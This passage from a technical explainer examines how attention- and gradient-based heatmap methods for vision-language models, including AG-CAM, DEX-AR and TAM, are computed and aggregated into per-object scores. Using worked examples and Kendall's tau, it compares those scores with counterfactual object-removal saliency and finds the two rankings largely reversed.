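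The formula combines sigmoid values with gradients taken with respect to softmax weights. Leem and Seo argue that taking the gradients with respect to the sigmoid values instead would make little difference. This requires the ratio A(1 − A) / (G(1 − G)) to be close to one, where A is the softmax weight and G is the sigmoid value. They assume it is close to one because attention scores vary smoothly. But when all 197 scores are zero, the smoothest possible case, each softmax weight is 1/197 and each sigmoid value is 0.5, so the ratio is about 0.02. Rescaling the map would remove the ratio's effect if it were the same for every patch in every head, but it differs between patches when attention is uneven.

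The sigmoid also means that AG-CAM can produce different maps for computations with the same softmax weights and output. Adding the same number to every score in a row changes the sigmoid values but not the softmax weights, so the model's output stays the same. In the example with weights of 0.6 and 0.1 and gradients of 0.1 and 2.0, the second patch contributes 3.3 times as much to the logit as the first. The scores behind those weights could be 0 and −1.79, which give sigmoid values of 0.50 and 0.14, and AG-CAM would then rate the second patch nearly six times as high as the first. If every score were 3 higher, the sigmoid values would be 0.95 and 0.77, and AG-CAM would rate the second patch 16 times as high.

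If softmax weights were used instead of sigmoid values, each term would be a weight multiplied by its gradient, which is a first-order estimate of that weight's contribution. Sigmoid values produce smoother maps that cover more of the object, but their terms cannot be interpreted this way. On ImageNet photographs, AG-CAM's maps scored 0.52 for overlap with the labelled objects, compared with 0.09 for raw attention, where 1 is a perfect match.

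Leem and Seo also tested AG-CAM by comparing how the classifier's confidence fell when they removed the highest-ranked pixels first with how it fell when they removed the lowest-ranked first. AG-CAM scored best, with an area of 0.369 between the two curves, compared with 0.340 for an earlier relevance method, 0.269 for attention rollout, 0.190 for raw attention and 0.069 for Grad-CAM. The sigmoid evidently did not ruin the ranking in that classifier. Unlike a VLM writing a sentence, though, the classifier had one label to explain and a class token that gathered the evidence for it.

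### The extension to question answering

*Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* adapts AG-CAM to VLMs that answer questions about charts. Its algorithm first runs the model on the image and the question. At every position s in the sequence, it takes the highest logit over the vocabulary, and it adds these up into a single score:

y = Σ_s max_v logit(s, v)

A single backward pass then gives the gradient of y with respect to the attention weights in a chosen range of layers. In each layer, the algorithm multiplies the weights by the positive part of their gradients, sums the result over the heads and takes the row for one question token, such as "Japan". It adds these rows over the chosen layers and keeps only the columns for the image. It then rescales the numbers, arranges them in a grid and lays them over the chart.

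The paper notes that this differs from Leem and Seo's method in that it works with sequences of text, gives a map for each question token, and allows any range of layers. The meaning of the score y also changes. The paper's text describes y as a sum of output probabilities, but the formula adds logits. The sequence consists of the image tokens and the question, so with 768 image tokens and a ten-token question, y has 778 terms. Only the last term concerns the answer, and it covers only the answer's first token. The other terms concern what the model would predict after each image token and each earlier question token.

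In a model with a causal mask, the last token's attention weights can influence only the prediction at its own position, so the extra terms do not affect its map. That map does explain the first token of the answer. The attention of "Japan" also affects the predictions at all later positions, so a chart bar that is bright in its map could have helped the model predict the next word of the question. In PaliGemma, image and question tokens can all attend to one another, so even the last token's attention can affect the extra terms.

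The paper mostly uses softmax weights because the sigmoid added noise to maps of charts, but it offers both options and a choice of layers. For ChartGemma, a VLM trained on charts, the authors looked at the maps and judged that those from layer 13 most clearly showed spatial reasoning related to the answer. They acknowledge that interpreting the maps can be more of an art than a science.

In one of the paper's examples, ChartGemma was asked which city's metro system has the most stations. It answered "Beijing", but the map was brightest on Shanghai, the correct answer. The paper takes this as a sign that the model can find the right part of a chart and still give the wrong answer. The map might equally have missed whatever led the model to answer "Beijing". Erasing each city's bubble in turn would help decide between these explanations.

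### Gradient-weighted relevance

AG-CAM adds up what a token reads directly in each layer. Chefer and colleagues also follow information that passes through other tokens, as attention rollout does, but use gradients to decide how much each connection counts. For every layer, they compute a table

Ā = mean over heads of ReLU(A ⊙ ∂y / ∂A)

The method starts with a relevance table R equal to the identity matrix I, so each token is relevant only to itself. It then goes through the layers in order, replacing R with R + ĀR at each one. In the final table, the row for the token that produces the output gives the relevance of every image token.

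For two layers, multiplying this out gives

R = I + Ā₁ + Ā₂ + Ā₂Ā₁

The sum Ā₁ + Ā₂ contains the direct connections, which AG-CAM adds up if it uses softmax weights. The product Ā₂Ā₁ adds the connections through an intermediate token. Suppose the two weights in the rollout example, 0.5 and 0.4, have gradients of 0.1 and 0.2. With one head, the entries are 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so the image token receives 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.004 through the word "rod". AG-CAM's map for the answer position would omit this connection.

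However, the product is not a first-order estimate of the indirect effect. The gradient in the first layer already reflects how later layers use the information, so multiplying by a second gradient counts part of that influence twice. The balance between direct and indirect connections also depends on the scale of the score y. Doubling y doubles every gradient, which doubles the direct terms but quadruples the product.

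Chefer and colleagues tested their method on a vision transformer by removing image patches in order of relevance and measuring the area under the model's accuracy curve. When they removed the most relevant patches first, where a smaller area is better, their method scored 17.3, rollout 20.1, raw attention 24.0 and their version of Grad-CAM 34.1. Grad-CAM also did worse than raw attention in Leem and Seo's test, so adding gradients does not by itself make a map more faithful.

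Bousselham and colleagues adapt Chefer and colleagues' method to VLMs by computing a separate relevance table for each generated token, using the gradient of that token's logit. They also add up the heads before applying the ReLU, instead of applying it to each head first. If two heads give 0.3 and −0.4, the original method averages 0.3 and 0 to get 0.15, while the adapted method gets zero because the sum is negative. On LLaVA-1.5, the adapted method took 6.2 seconds per image, compared with 0.66 for Grad-CAM and 0.45 for raw attention.

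*Can Vision-Language Models Count?* adds the identity matrix to each layer's table, rescales every row to sum to one and multiplies together only the last few layers' tables. Its formula uses the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, and this loss falls as the chosen word becomes more likely. The ReLU therefore keeps the attention weights whose increase would make the word less likely. The paper's text instead describes keeping attention that helps the prediction, so the code may reverse the sign before applying the ReLU.

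### Choices missing from published comparisons

Knowing a method's name is not enough to reproduce its map. Bousselham and colleagues give the formula and score for their Grad-CAM baseline, but identify the layer only as "a specific layer". Their version of attention multiplied by gradient covers all layers. At each layer, they convert the current vector at the answer position directly into logits and take the gradient of the result. This leaves out what later layers do with the information, so the maps can differ from those of AG-CAM even when both methods use softmax weights.

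Wen and colleagues compare heatmaps with object removal, but leave out more details of how they computed the heatmaps. They say each method gives a separate map for every generated token. They do not say, in the main text or the appendices, which internal values they used as channels for Grad-CAM, which layer these came from, or whether they averaged the gradients over the image. For AG-CAM, they cite Leem and Seo's method for classifiers, but do not describe how they adapted it to text or whether they kept the sigmoid. They also do not report whether they took gradients of logits or log-probabilities, which layers they combined, or how they normalised the maps.

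Each of these choices can change which object ranks highest. In the worked example, averaging the gradients raised one cell from zero to nearly the maximum. In the AG-CAM example, a shift in scores that had no effect on the model changed the ratio between two patches from 6 to 16. Wen and colleagues' results therefore apply to the versions they ran, and someone repeating the comparison from the paper alone could get different rankings from methods with the same names.

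## From one map per generated word to one score per object

Each heatmap method produces 20 saliency maps for a 20-token description, but removing an object gives only one number for that object. To compare the two, Wen and colleagues reduced the maps to one score per object. They first kept the highest value from any token's map at each place in the image. They then took the highest of these values inside the object's segmentation mask, the set of pixels that a separate model had assigned to the object.

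### The two maxima as one formula

Let H_t(p) be the value at place p in the map for token t, and let M_o be the mask of object o. The object's score is

S(o) = max_{p in M_o} max_t H_t(p) = max_t max_{p in M_o} H_t(p)

Taking the maximum over tokens first or over mask cells first gives the same score, which is the largest value for any token in any cell. With 20 tokens and a mask of 30 cells, the score is the largest of 600 values, and the other 599 could take any lower values without changing it.

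The order matters when one step takes a mean and the other takes a maximum. Suppose an object covers two cells, with values of 0.8 and 0 in the map for "white" and 0 and 0.8 in the map for "bird". Averaging the maps first gives 0.4 in both cells, so the object's maximum is 0.4. Taking each map's maximum first gives 0.8 for both words, so the mean is 0.8.

### How one spike can reverse a ranking

The table shows two objects' highest values in the maps for three tokens. The numbers are invented.

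| | "The" | "white" | "bird" | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object A (bird) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Object B (fishing rod) | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

The maximum ranks the rod first because of a single value in the map for "The", a word that describes neither object. The mean ranks the bird first. If erasing the bird changed the description more than erasing the rod did, only the mean's ranking would match the removal test, even though both rankings come from the same maps.

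*Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (2025) gives an example of such spikes in a caption by Qwen2-VL-2B, where the maps for "with" and the full stop were much brighter than those for the objects. Li, Wang and colleagues also measured the problem on 5,000 photographs, using the nouns' maps to set a brightness threshold. For function words such as "the" and "and", 52 percent of the image was below this threshold with their version of Grad-CAM, and 93 percent with raw attention. Raw attention was therefore much less prone to the problem, but on a grid of 768 cells the remaining 7 percent is about 55 cells, and a single bright cell is enough to set the maximum.

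These figures don't show how often a function word decided a ranking in Wen and colleagues' study. Li and colleagues' Grad-CAM differs from the gradient-based maps described earlier because it converts the final vector at each image token directly into a logit for the word. Wen and colleagues say they combined the maps of all tokens, and mention no filter for function words.

### Object size, noise, length and normalisation

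The choice between maximum, mean and sum inside a mask affects large and small objects differently. The next table compares a large object with one bright part, a large object that is dim all over and a small, moderately bright object.

| Object | Values in the mask | Maximum | Mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, partly bright | 4 cells at 0.8, 36 at 0 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 3.2 |
| Large, dim | 40 cells at 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
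| Small | 4 cells at 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.2 |

Each rule gives a different order. The sum ranks the small object last, because even a faint background adds up over 40 cells. The mean ranks it first, because dark cells lower the partly bright object's average.

The maximum also favours large objects when the map is noisy, because a larger mask is more likely to contain a spike. Suppose each value has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spike, independently of the others. Over 20 tokens, an object of 4 cells has an 8 percent chance of containing at least one spike, and an object of 40 cells has a 55 percent chance. Noise is usually correlated between neighbouring cells, which would narrow the gap but not reverse it.

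The bias towards large objects is unlikely on its own to explain the negative correlations that Wen and colleagues found between heatmap scores and removal effects. Erasing larger objects tended to change the models' descriptions more, so it would tend to make the two rankings agree.

The masks also affect the scores. Wen and colleagues merged masks with the same label if they were less than 30 pixels apart, so a cluster of candles counts as one object and gets the highest value on any candle. They also widened each mask by about 12 pixels on every side before erasing the object. They do not say whether they used the widened masks to score the heatmaps. If they did, a rod 4 pixels thick would have a mask about 27 pixels thick, and a bright spot beside the rod would count towards its score. They discarded masks that covered more than 30 percent of the image, which limits how much the masks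 differ in size.

Averaging over tokens reduces the influence of isolated spikes. In *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps*, Fanelli, Cetinic and colleagues (2026) needed one map for each phrase, such as "loose brushwork". Taking the maximum kept stray peaks from single tokens, while using only the first token could miss the distinctive part of a phrase if it came later. They informally inspected some of the maps and chose the mean because it gave the most coherent picture. This suggests that averaging gives tidier maps, but it does not show that the mean better predicts the effect of removing something from the image.

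Filtering each map before combining them is another option, but it can erase thin objects. A three-by-three median filter ranks the nine values in its window and replaces the center one with the middle of the ranking. A rod one cell wide fills only three of the nine cells, so the filter replaces it with background. Li and colleagues developed a filter that also gives some weight to values near the middle of the ranking, partly because the median overlooked weaker responses.

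Within one description, the sum and the mean over tokens always rank objects the same way, because the mean divides every object's total by the same number of tokens. Across images, the two rankings can differ because descriptions vary in length. The sum tends to grow with each word, while the mean falls if the added words concern other things. *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* (2024) describes a similar effect in medical scans. The model there has a separate saliency map for each point of a lesion it marks, and averaging these maps gives systematically lower values for larger lesions. The paper instead keeps the value with the largest magnitude at each place, along with its sign.

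The maximum over tokens can rise but never fall as the description gets longer. In the random-spike example, going from 20 to 40 tokens raises the small object's chance of containing one from 8 to 15 percent. Wen and colleagues limited this effect by asking for a single sentence, but they also asked the models to leave out objects that did not help explain the scene. An object left out of the sentence still gets a score, which comes entirely from the maps of words about other things.

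Normalising each token's map can make the maximum almost useless. Each normalised map runs from 0 to 1, so it reaches 1 somewhere, however weak the original map was. In the example of the bird and the rod, suppose the lowest value in each map is zero and the highest falls on one of the two objects. After normalisation, the rod has a 1 in the map for "The" and the bird has a 1 in the other two. Both objects then have a maximum score of 1, although their means are 0.80 for the bird and 0.40 for the rod. Without normalisation, a token whose map has generally larger values can decide the whole ranking.

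*Global Saliency* (2019), which measures how much image classifiers depend on artefacts in their training data, averages a map's values inside a mask. It notes that this works directly only for maps that satisfy completeness, meaning that their values add up to the output they explain. Other maps need normalising within the image or across the dataset. It also proposes an alternative, the share of the most salient pixels that lie inside the mask. Rescaling the map does not change this share, but a larger object can still contain more of those pixels.

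Wen and colleagues report only the maximum for the VLM's heatmaps. They compared the maximum and the mean for two salient-object detectors, which take only an image as input, and the maximum matched people's rankings better. That does not settle which rule suits a VLM's maps, because the detectors produce one map per image rather than one per generated word, so they have no maps for function words.

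### Words that depend mostly on the preceding text

An explanation of a whole description should give more weight to words that a different image could have changed. For example, the map for "of" in "a bunch of trash" may have a bright spot, but that spot has little to do with why the description mentions trash.

The map for a word about the image can also partly reflect earlier words. In an example from Li and colleagues, the map for "fork" was also bright in areas associated with "plate", which the caption had already mentioned. Their method, the Token Activation Map (TAM), estimates this interference from the maps of related earlier tokens and subtracts it. They call this "estimated causal inference", but it removes nothing from the image. TAM raised the score from 30.1 to 39.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines how well maps cover named objects with how dark they stay for function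 words.

Li and colleagues chose to test plausibility instead of faithfulness. They argue that altering the image changes the words the model writes, so there may be no matching word whose confidence can be compared. This is a problem if the model writes a new description each time, but an experimenter can avoid it by keeping the original text fixed and measuring the probability the model assigns to it after the image is altered.

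*GLIMPSE* does not discard function words. It argues that they matter a great deal in predicting the next token and often have clean maps. It gives each token a weight proportional to

p_t · a_t

where p_t is the probability the model gave the token and a_t is the token's average relevance to the words of the prompt. In one example, the model wrongly reported noodles among some dishes. The word had a low probability, so its map counted for little in the combined heatmap.

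However, a model can be confident in a word without relying on the image. "Of" may have a probability near 1 because the preceding text makes it obvious, which would increase its weight unless its relevance to the prompt is low. Removing both parts of the weighting lowered *GLIMPSE*'s score for agreement with human attention from 1.014 to 0.780. The weights therefore brought the maps closer to human attention, but the paper does not repeat its deletion test without the weights.

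### DEX-AR's maps and token weights

Bousselham and colleagues' method, DEX-AR, gives less weight to tokens that depend more on text than on the image. It first makes a separate map for each generated token. As in their version of attention multiplied by gradient, it computes the chosen word's logit from each layer's own vector and takes the gradient of that logit with respect to the layer's attention weights. g(l, h, j) denotes this gradient for layer l, head h and token j in the sequence.

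The next step decides how much each head should count:

w(l, h) = ReLU(max_{image j} g(l, h, j) − max_{text j} g(l, h, j))

The text includes both the prompt and the words already written. If a head's largest gradient is 0.8 on the image and 0.3 on the text, its weight is 0.5. If the text has the larger gradient, the head's weight is zero. The map for token t at image token p is then

E_t(p) = norm(Σ_l Σ_h w(l, h) · g(l, h, p))

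where norm rescales the map to run from 0 to 1. This formula has no ReLU on the gradients in the final sum, but the paper's ablation adds one and finds that it improves the overlap with object outlines.

The map does not include the attention weight, so a patch can be bright even if the model barely attended to it, as long as attending to it more would have raised the word's logit. In the earlier example of two patches with gradients of 0.1 and 2.0, DEX-AR would score the second patch 20 times as high as the first for that one head, although the second contributed only about three times as much to the logit.

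Bousselham and colleagues use the maximum to find heads that respond strongly to some part of the image, which is a different purpose from its use in Wen and colleagues' score. Averaging over the whole image would favour heads that respond to something large, such as the sky, over heads that respond to something small, such as a tennis ball. On LLaVA-1.5, a measure of how strongly the map highlighted the object rose from 1.64 to 3.64 when heads were selected by their maximum, and fell to 1.09 when they were selected by their average.

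To combine the maps, DEX-AR gives each token a weight that compares the largest gradients over all layers and heads:

δ_t = ReLU(max_{l, h, image j} g − max_{l, h, text j} g)

The map for the whole sentence is

E(p) = norm(Σ_t δ_t · E_t(p))

Suppose the largest image and text gradients are 0.2 and 0.7 for "The", 0.6 and 0.5 for "white", and 0.9 and 0.4 for "bird". The token weights are then 0, 0.1 and 0.5. Suppose also that DEX-AR's token maps match the normalised maps in the example of the bird and the rod, and that each object's peak stays in the same place from map to map. The bird then scores 0.60 and the rod 0.07 before the final rescaling. The spike for "The" has no effect because that word's weight is 0.

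Bousselham and colleagues show this within a single word. A model described a pile of old things, including a "suitcase", which it wrote as two tokens, "suit" and "case". The map for "suit" highlighted the suitcases, while DEX-AR reduced the contribution of "case" to zero because the model could complete the word from the text. "Case" still depends indirectly on the picture, since the model would probably not have written it without "suit". The sentence map includes this indirect dependence only through the map for "suit".

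The same rule can go wrong when information about the image reaches the answer through text tokens. In the task with shapes and letters, some heads carried the matching panel's location from the word "star" to the answer. A large gradient on "star" would lower the answer's weight, even though the location came from the image. Comparing two maxima may also give later words in a description lower weights simply because more text tokens precede them, and any of those tokens could have a large gradient.

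### How well DEX-AR performs

Bousselham and colleagues tested the sentence maps by replacing pixels with a uniform colour, in steps of 10 percent up to 90 percent of the image. At each step they measured the perplexity of the same correct text, which is higher when the model finds the text less probable, and divided it by the perplexity for the intact image. The score is the area under the curve of this ratio against the fraction of pixels replaced, so it would be 0.9 if replacing pixels had no effect. A good map should give a high score when the highest-ranked pixels are replaced first and a low score when the lowest-ranked are replaced first. The table gives the results for 5,000 ImageNet photographs. BakLLaVA is a variant of LLaVA with a different language model.

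| Method | LLaVA-1.5: highest first | Lowest first | BakLLaVA: highest first | Lowest first | PaliGemma: highest first | Lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 2.17 | 1.01 | 11.47 | 4.36 | 1.71 | 1.45 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.43 | 1.10 | 7.49 | 4.39 | 1.74 | 0.87 |
| Attention × gradient | 1.94 | 1.00 | 12.60 | 3.74 | 1.74 | 1.32 |
| DEX-AR | 2.31 | 0.96 | 18.10 | 2.48 | 2.71 | 0.90 |

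DEX-AR did best in all three models when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first. It also beat TAM on LLaVA-1.5, where TAM scored 1.82 and 1.03. Raw attention was also informative on these photographs, since removing its brightest regions first did more damage in every model than removing its darkest regions first.

The advantage was smaller on 1,000 questions from VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs. On LLaVA-1.5, DEX-AR scored 0.93 when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first and 0.77 when the lowest-ranked were removed first, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for raw attention. The adapted version of Chefer and colleagues' method matched DEX-AR's 0.93. All the highest-first scores were close to the 0.9 expected if removing pixels had no effect, so this test gives little evidence about which regions the answers needed.

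DEX-AR's maps usually overlapped more with objects' outlines than the alternative methods' maps did. PaliGemma was a partial exception, because 20 percent of the total brightness of DEX-AR's map fell on the objects, compared with 27 percent for Grad-CAM.

To test the token weights, Bousselham and colleagues built sentences such as "I see a bus as well as a car" from photograph labels. They knew which tokens named objects and which were filler, so they could measure how much the method favoured the object words. On their scale, the ratio was 9 without weighting, 17 with head weights alone, 89 with token weights alone and 96 with both. The token weights evidently separate object words from filler, but the test does not show how much each word depended on the image, because the object and filler labels came from the sentence template.

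The deletion results also don't show how much the token weights helped. The competing methods add up their token maps without weights, so DEX-AR differs from them both in its maps and in how it combines those maps. Bousselham and colleagues did not repeat the deletion test with the token weights switched off, or with those weights applied to raw attention or Grad-CAM.

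## Measuring importance by removing objects, and how the three maps compare

The deletion tests in DEX-AR check whether the pixels a map ranks highest matter to the model. Counterfactual Semantic Saliency (CSS), which Wen and colleagues introduced, scores an object without a map, by measuring how much the meaning of the model's descriptions changes when the object is removed from the photograph. It requires only the model's text, so researchers can also apply it to models whose internal values are not public.

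The method comes from research on human eye movements. In *Eye movements during free viewing to maximize scene understanding*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2025) studied which objects people need to see to understand a scene. Their example is a photograph of someone replacing the batteries of a TV remote control, with sunglasses and a bright blue sheet of paper nearby. Removing the remote control greatly changes people's descriptions of the scene, but removing the blue sheet, which stands out most, barely changes them.

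In Murlidaran and Eckstein's experiments, people described photographs with and without each object, and a separate group rated how similar the descriptions were. Software also compared the descriptions, and its scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.70 to 0.72, nearly as well as the raters' scores correlated with each other (0.75). CSS therefore uses software instead of human raters.

### From a photograph to a set of edited copies

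The photographs come from OSIE, a collection of 700 everyday indoor and outdoor scenes. Wen, Skaza and colleagues (2026) use the same selection of scenes in *Semantic Saliency from Multi-Modal Large Language Model Scene Understanding Maps*, a follow-up study on where people look. They note that most OSIE pictures contain several prominent objects rather than one in the middle, which makes them suitable for ranking objects.

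First, OpenAI's GPT-4o lists the objects in the photograph, leaving out background such as sky, sea and ground. It does this twice, with random sampling, and then merges the two lists. If one list contains "man in black" and the other "person in black", the merged list keeps only one. An entry such as "man with umbrella" becomes two objects, "man with umbrella" and "umbrella". Wen and colleagues found that making more than two lists added few new objects, and they did not aim for a complete list. The background and any objects GPT-4o missed get no score.

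Next, Meta's segmentation model SAM 3 finds the pixels that belong to each listed object. The model takes a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and returns a mask for every matching object (*SAM 3*, 2025). Wen, Skaza and colleagues keep masks with a confidence of at least 0.4. If two masks share more than 95 percent of the area they cover together, they drop one as a duplicate. They then apply the merging, size limit and widening described earlier.

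The rule for duplicates keeps an object that is part of another. If the umbrella takes up a fifth of the mask for "man with umbrella", both masks stay, and erasing the man may erase the umbrella too.

To erase an object, the software lays a transparent red mask over it and sends the picture to Nano Banana 2, a Google image generation model (Raisinghani, 2026), with a prompt to remove the object under the mask and nothing else. Inpainting, which fills the gap with a plausible background, has an advantage over painting the gap in one colour, because a grey patch in the shape of a fishing rod would still show that something long and thin had been there. A photograph with four masks yields four edited copies, each missing one object.

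Fourteen people recruited online then compared the edited copies with the originals and judged whether the object was gone. Two people judged each copy. If either answered no, the researchers checked the copy and discarded it if the removal had failed. They also dropped any photograph left with fewer than three usable copies. This left 307 photographs and 1,306 edited copies, an average of 4.25 objects per photograph.

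The annotators did not judge whether the edited scene was still physically plausible. Wen, Skaza and colleagues illustrate the problem with a picture of two people fighting next to a table with bottles and plates on it. If the software erases only the table, the bottles and plates float in mid-air. A description of the edited picture might mention the floating objects, and the table would then get a high score even though it has nothing to do with the fight.

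### From descriptions to a score

The software prompts the model under test for a one-sentence best guess at what is happening in the original photograph and in every edited copy. Because the model samples its words at random, its descriptions vary, so the software collects five of each image. A photograph with four objects therefore requires 25 descriptions. If a model reasons in writing before it answers, only the final description counts.

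An embedding model called Jasper turns each description into a vector. Sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how close two directions are by multiplying the vectors' matching components, adding up the products and dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths. Two vectors that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

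Let d_1 to d_n be the descriptions of the original, d′_1 to d′_m the descriptions of the copy without object o, and e(d) the vector for description d. The object's score is

CSS(o) = 1 − (1/nm) Σ_j Σ_k cos(e(d_j), e(d′_k))

With five descriptions of each image, the sum covers 25 pairs. The table shows a smaller example with two descriptions of each image and invented similarities.

| | Without the bird, description 1 | Without the bird, description 2 | Without the rod, description 1 | Without the rod, description 2 |
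|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, description 1 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Original, description 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The average similarity is 0.80 for the copy without the bird and 0.97 for the copy without the rod. The bird's CSS is therefore 0.20 and the rod's is 0.03.

An object with no influence can still score above zero, because two descriptions of the same unedited photograph also differ in wording. If their average similarity is 0.97, such an object will score about 0.03. This baseline is the same for every object in a photograph, so it does not affect their ranking, but it makes scores from different photographs harder to compare.

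CSS also rises if removing an object makes the descriptions more varied. Suppose every description of the original has the vector (1, 0), and the two descriptions of the edited copy have the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Their average, (0.8, 0), points in the original direction, but each has a similarity of only 0.8 to the original, so the object scores 0.20. Scattered guesses and a clear new interpretation are both real effects of removing an object, and they can therefore produce equally high scores.

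Five descriptions are a small sample, so two objects with similar effects may swap places in the CSS ranking by chance. These random errors move the correlation between CSS and any other ranking closer to zero, but they would not turn a positive correlation into a negative one.

### Checks on the editing and the embeddings

The study mainly aimed to compare models with people. It found that models' scores depended more than people's did on an object's size, position and contrast, and less on whether the object was a person. Wen and colleagues collected 16,603 usable descriptions from people, about ten for each image, and used the same formula to calculate a human CSS for each object. Participants saw no more than one version of each scene and did not know that some pictures had been edited.

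An inpainting model fills gaps according to what it learned in training, so a shift in the description could come from the new background instead of the missing object. To test this, Wen and colleagues remade all 1,306 copies with the Mask-Aware Transformer (MAT), a different type of inpainting model, and re-evaluated all 19 VLMs. MAT sometimes leaves visible flaws, but its errors are unlikely to match those of Nano Banana 2. The models were still less likely than other people to pick out the object most important to people, and the differences in what their scores depended on also remained.

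Nano Banana 2 can also change parts of the picture outside the mask. In one photograph, removing a TV removed the glow of a pink light on the wall around it. Wen and colleagues measured such changes by comparing the pixels outside the mask before and after the removal. They used the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when two images are more alike. Removing larger objects tended to cause more unwanted change, but the relationship was weak (the correlation between object size and the ratio was −0.166).

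They then compared this ratio with CSS. For people, the rank correlation was 0.210, so copies with fewer unwanted changes tended to have higher scores. If unwanted changes were the main cause of the shifts in meaning, the correlation should be negative. Only one of the 19 models, gpt-5.4-nano, differed significantly from people on this test, and its correlation was weaker.

Wen and colleagues recomputed every score with two other embedding models, one from Alibaba and one from Google, to see how much the scores depended on Jasper. For Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, the model used for their heatmaps, the rank correlations between the three sets of scores ranged from 0.963 to 0.968. These correlations were calculated across all 1,306 copies together, so they partly reflect differences between photographs. The order of three or four objects with similar scores in a single photograph may be less stable.

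The way the model generates its descriptions had a larger effect. When Wen and colleagues had seven models with downloadable weights write a single description of each image, always choosing the most probable next token, the models' agreement with people dropped significantly. This test removed both the randomness and the repetition, so it does not show which of the two matters.

A further check suggests that the models' scores contain a good deal of signal. Wen and colleagues divided the photographs into quarters by how consistently people's descriptions pointed to the same most important object. The models' CSS picked out that object 92 percent of the time on average in the most consistent quarter and 34 percent in the least consistent, where a separate group of people did about as well, at 29 percent.

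Wen and colleagues ran these checks to support their comparison between models and people, and did not use them to recompute the correlations with heatmaps. The embedding check is the most relevant to those correlations because it includes the scores of the model that produced the heatmaps. The MAT check is less relevant because it shows that the differences between models and people persist, but not how much the ranking of objects within each photograph changed for Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct.

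### Kendall's tau on four objects

To compare a heatmap with CSS, Wen and colleagues ranked the objects in each photograph by both and computed Kendall's tau, the measure that Jain and Wallace used for words. With C pairs in the same order (concordant), D pairs in opposite orders (discordant) and no ties among n objects, the formula that Weisstein, in *Kendall Tau*, gives is

tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

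The denominator is the total number of pairs. The next table adds a boat and a bucket to the bird and rod example. The heatmap scores for the bird and the rod are the maximum values from the earlier example in which the rod had a spike in the map for "The".

| Object | CSS | Heatmap score |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Boat | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Bucket | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Fishing rod | 0.03 | 0.50 |

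Four objects form six pairs. Both rankings put the bird and the boat above the bucket, which makes two concordant pairs. They disagree on the order of the bird and the boat and on all three pairs that include the rod, which makes four discordant pairs. Tau is therefore (2 − 4) / 6, or −0.33.

Without the map for "The", the rod's heatmap score would be only 0.03. All three of its pairs would become concordant, and tau would rise to (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. With so few objects, one misplaced spike can turn fairly good agreement into a partly reversed ranking.

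In a four-object scene, a negative tau means that the heatmap did not rank the most important object first. If it had ranked the bird first, the bird's three pairs would all be concordant, and tau could not fall below zero even with the other three objects in reverse order. With five or six objects, tau can be slightly negative even when the top object is right.

The result for a single photograph is weak evidence. Four objects have 24 possible orders, and nine of them give a tau of −0.33 or lower, so an unrelated ranking would score this low 37.5 percent of the time. The average over many photographs is much more informative.

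### The three correlations

Wen and colleagues computed raw attention, Grad-CAM and AG-CAM maps for Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct. The table gives the average tau between CSS and the objects' maximum scores on each map.

| Map | Mean tau with CSS | Pairs in the same order as CSS |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | −0.335 | 33% |
| Grad-CAM | −0.300 | 35% |
| AG-CAM | −0.242 | 38% |
| Unrelated ranking | 0 | 50% |

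The percentages follow from tau. Without ties, the concordant and discordant shares add up to 1, and tau is the concordant share minus the discordant share, so the concordant share is (1 + tau) / 2. For raw attention, this is (1 − 0.335) / 2, or about 0.33. Each photograph counts equally in these averages, although a photograph with three objects has three pairs and one with six has 15.

Ties would change the percentages. Two objects tie, for example, if a ReLU has set a map to zero over both. If one of six pairs is concordant, three are discordant and two are tied, the formula still gives −0.33, but only 17 percent of the pairs are in the same order as CSS. Some versions of tau also use a different denominator when there are ties.

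Wen and colleagues report no confidence intervals for these correlations, but it is possible to estimate how far chance alone would move them. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation* gives the variance of tau for two unrelated rankings as

2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))

This is 0.41 for three objects and 0.13 for six. With 1,306 objects in 307 photographs, three to six in each, the standard error of the average is about 0.03 however the objects are distributed. Even AG-CAM's average is roughly eight standard errors below zero. The estimate assumes no ties and independent photographs, but neither assumption is likely to be wrong enough to make chance a plausible explanation.

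The ranking of the three methods is less certain. Raw attention and Grad-CAM differ by 0.035, about the standard error of one average. AG-CAM's advantage over raw attention is larger, at 0.093. All three methods used the same photographs, so a proper test would compare them photograph by photograph, which the published averages do not allow. The averages are therefore weak evidence that adding gradients to a map makes it more faithful.

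Wen and colleagues call the correlations "remarkably low" and describe the maps as either cluttered or too sparse, and often focused on irrelevant parts of the image. Those faults alone should produce a tau close to zero, because a map with randomly placed bright spots would put about half the pairs in the right order. The raw attention maps ordered only a third of the pairs correctly, so they tended to give higher scores to objects whose removal had less effect. An explanation has to account for this partial reversal, either through high scores on objects with little effect or through small removal effects for objects the model did use.

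Simply ranking objects by area would probably have done better than all three maps. Erasing larger objects tended to change the models' descriptions more, so this ranking should give a positive tau. Wen and colleagues do not include area as a baseline in the heatmap comparison.

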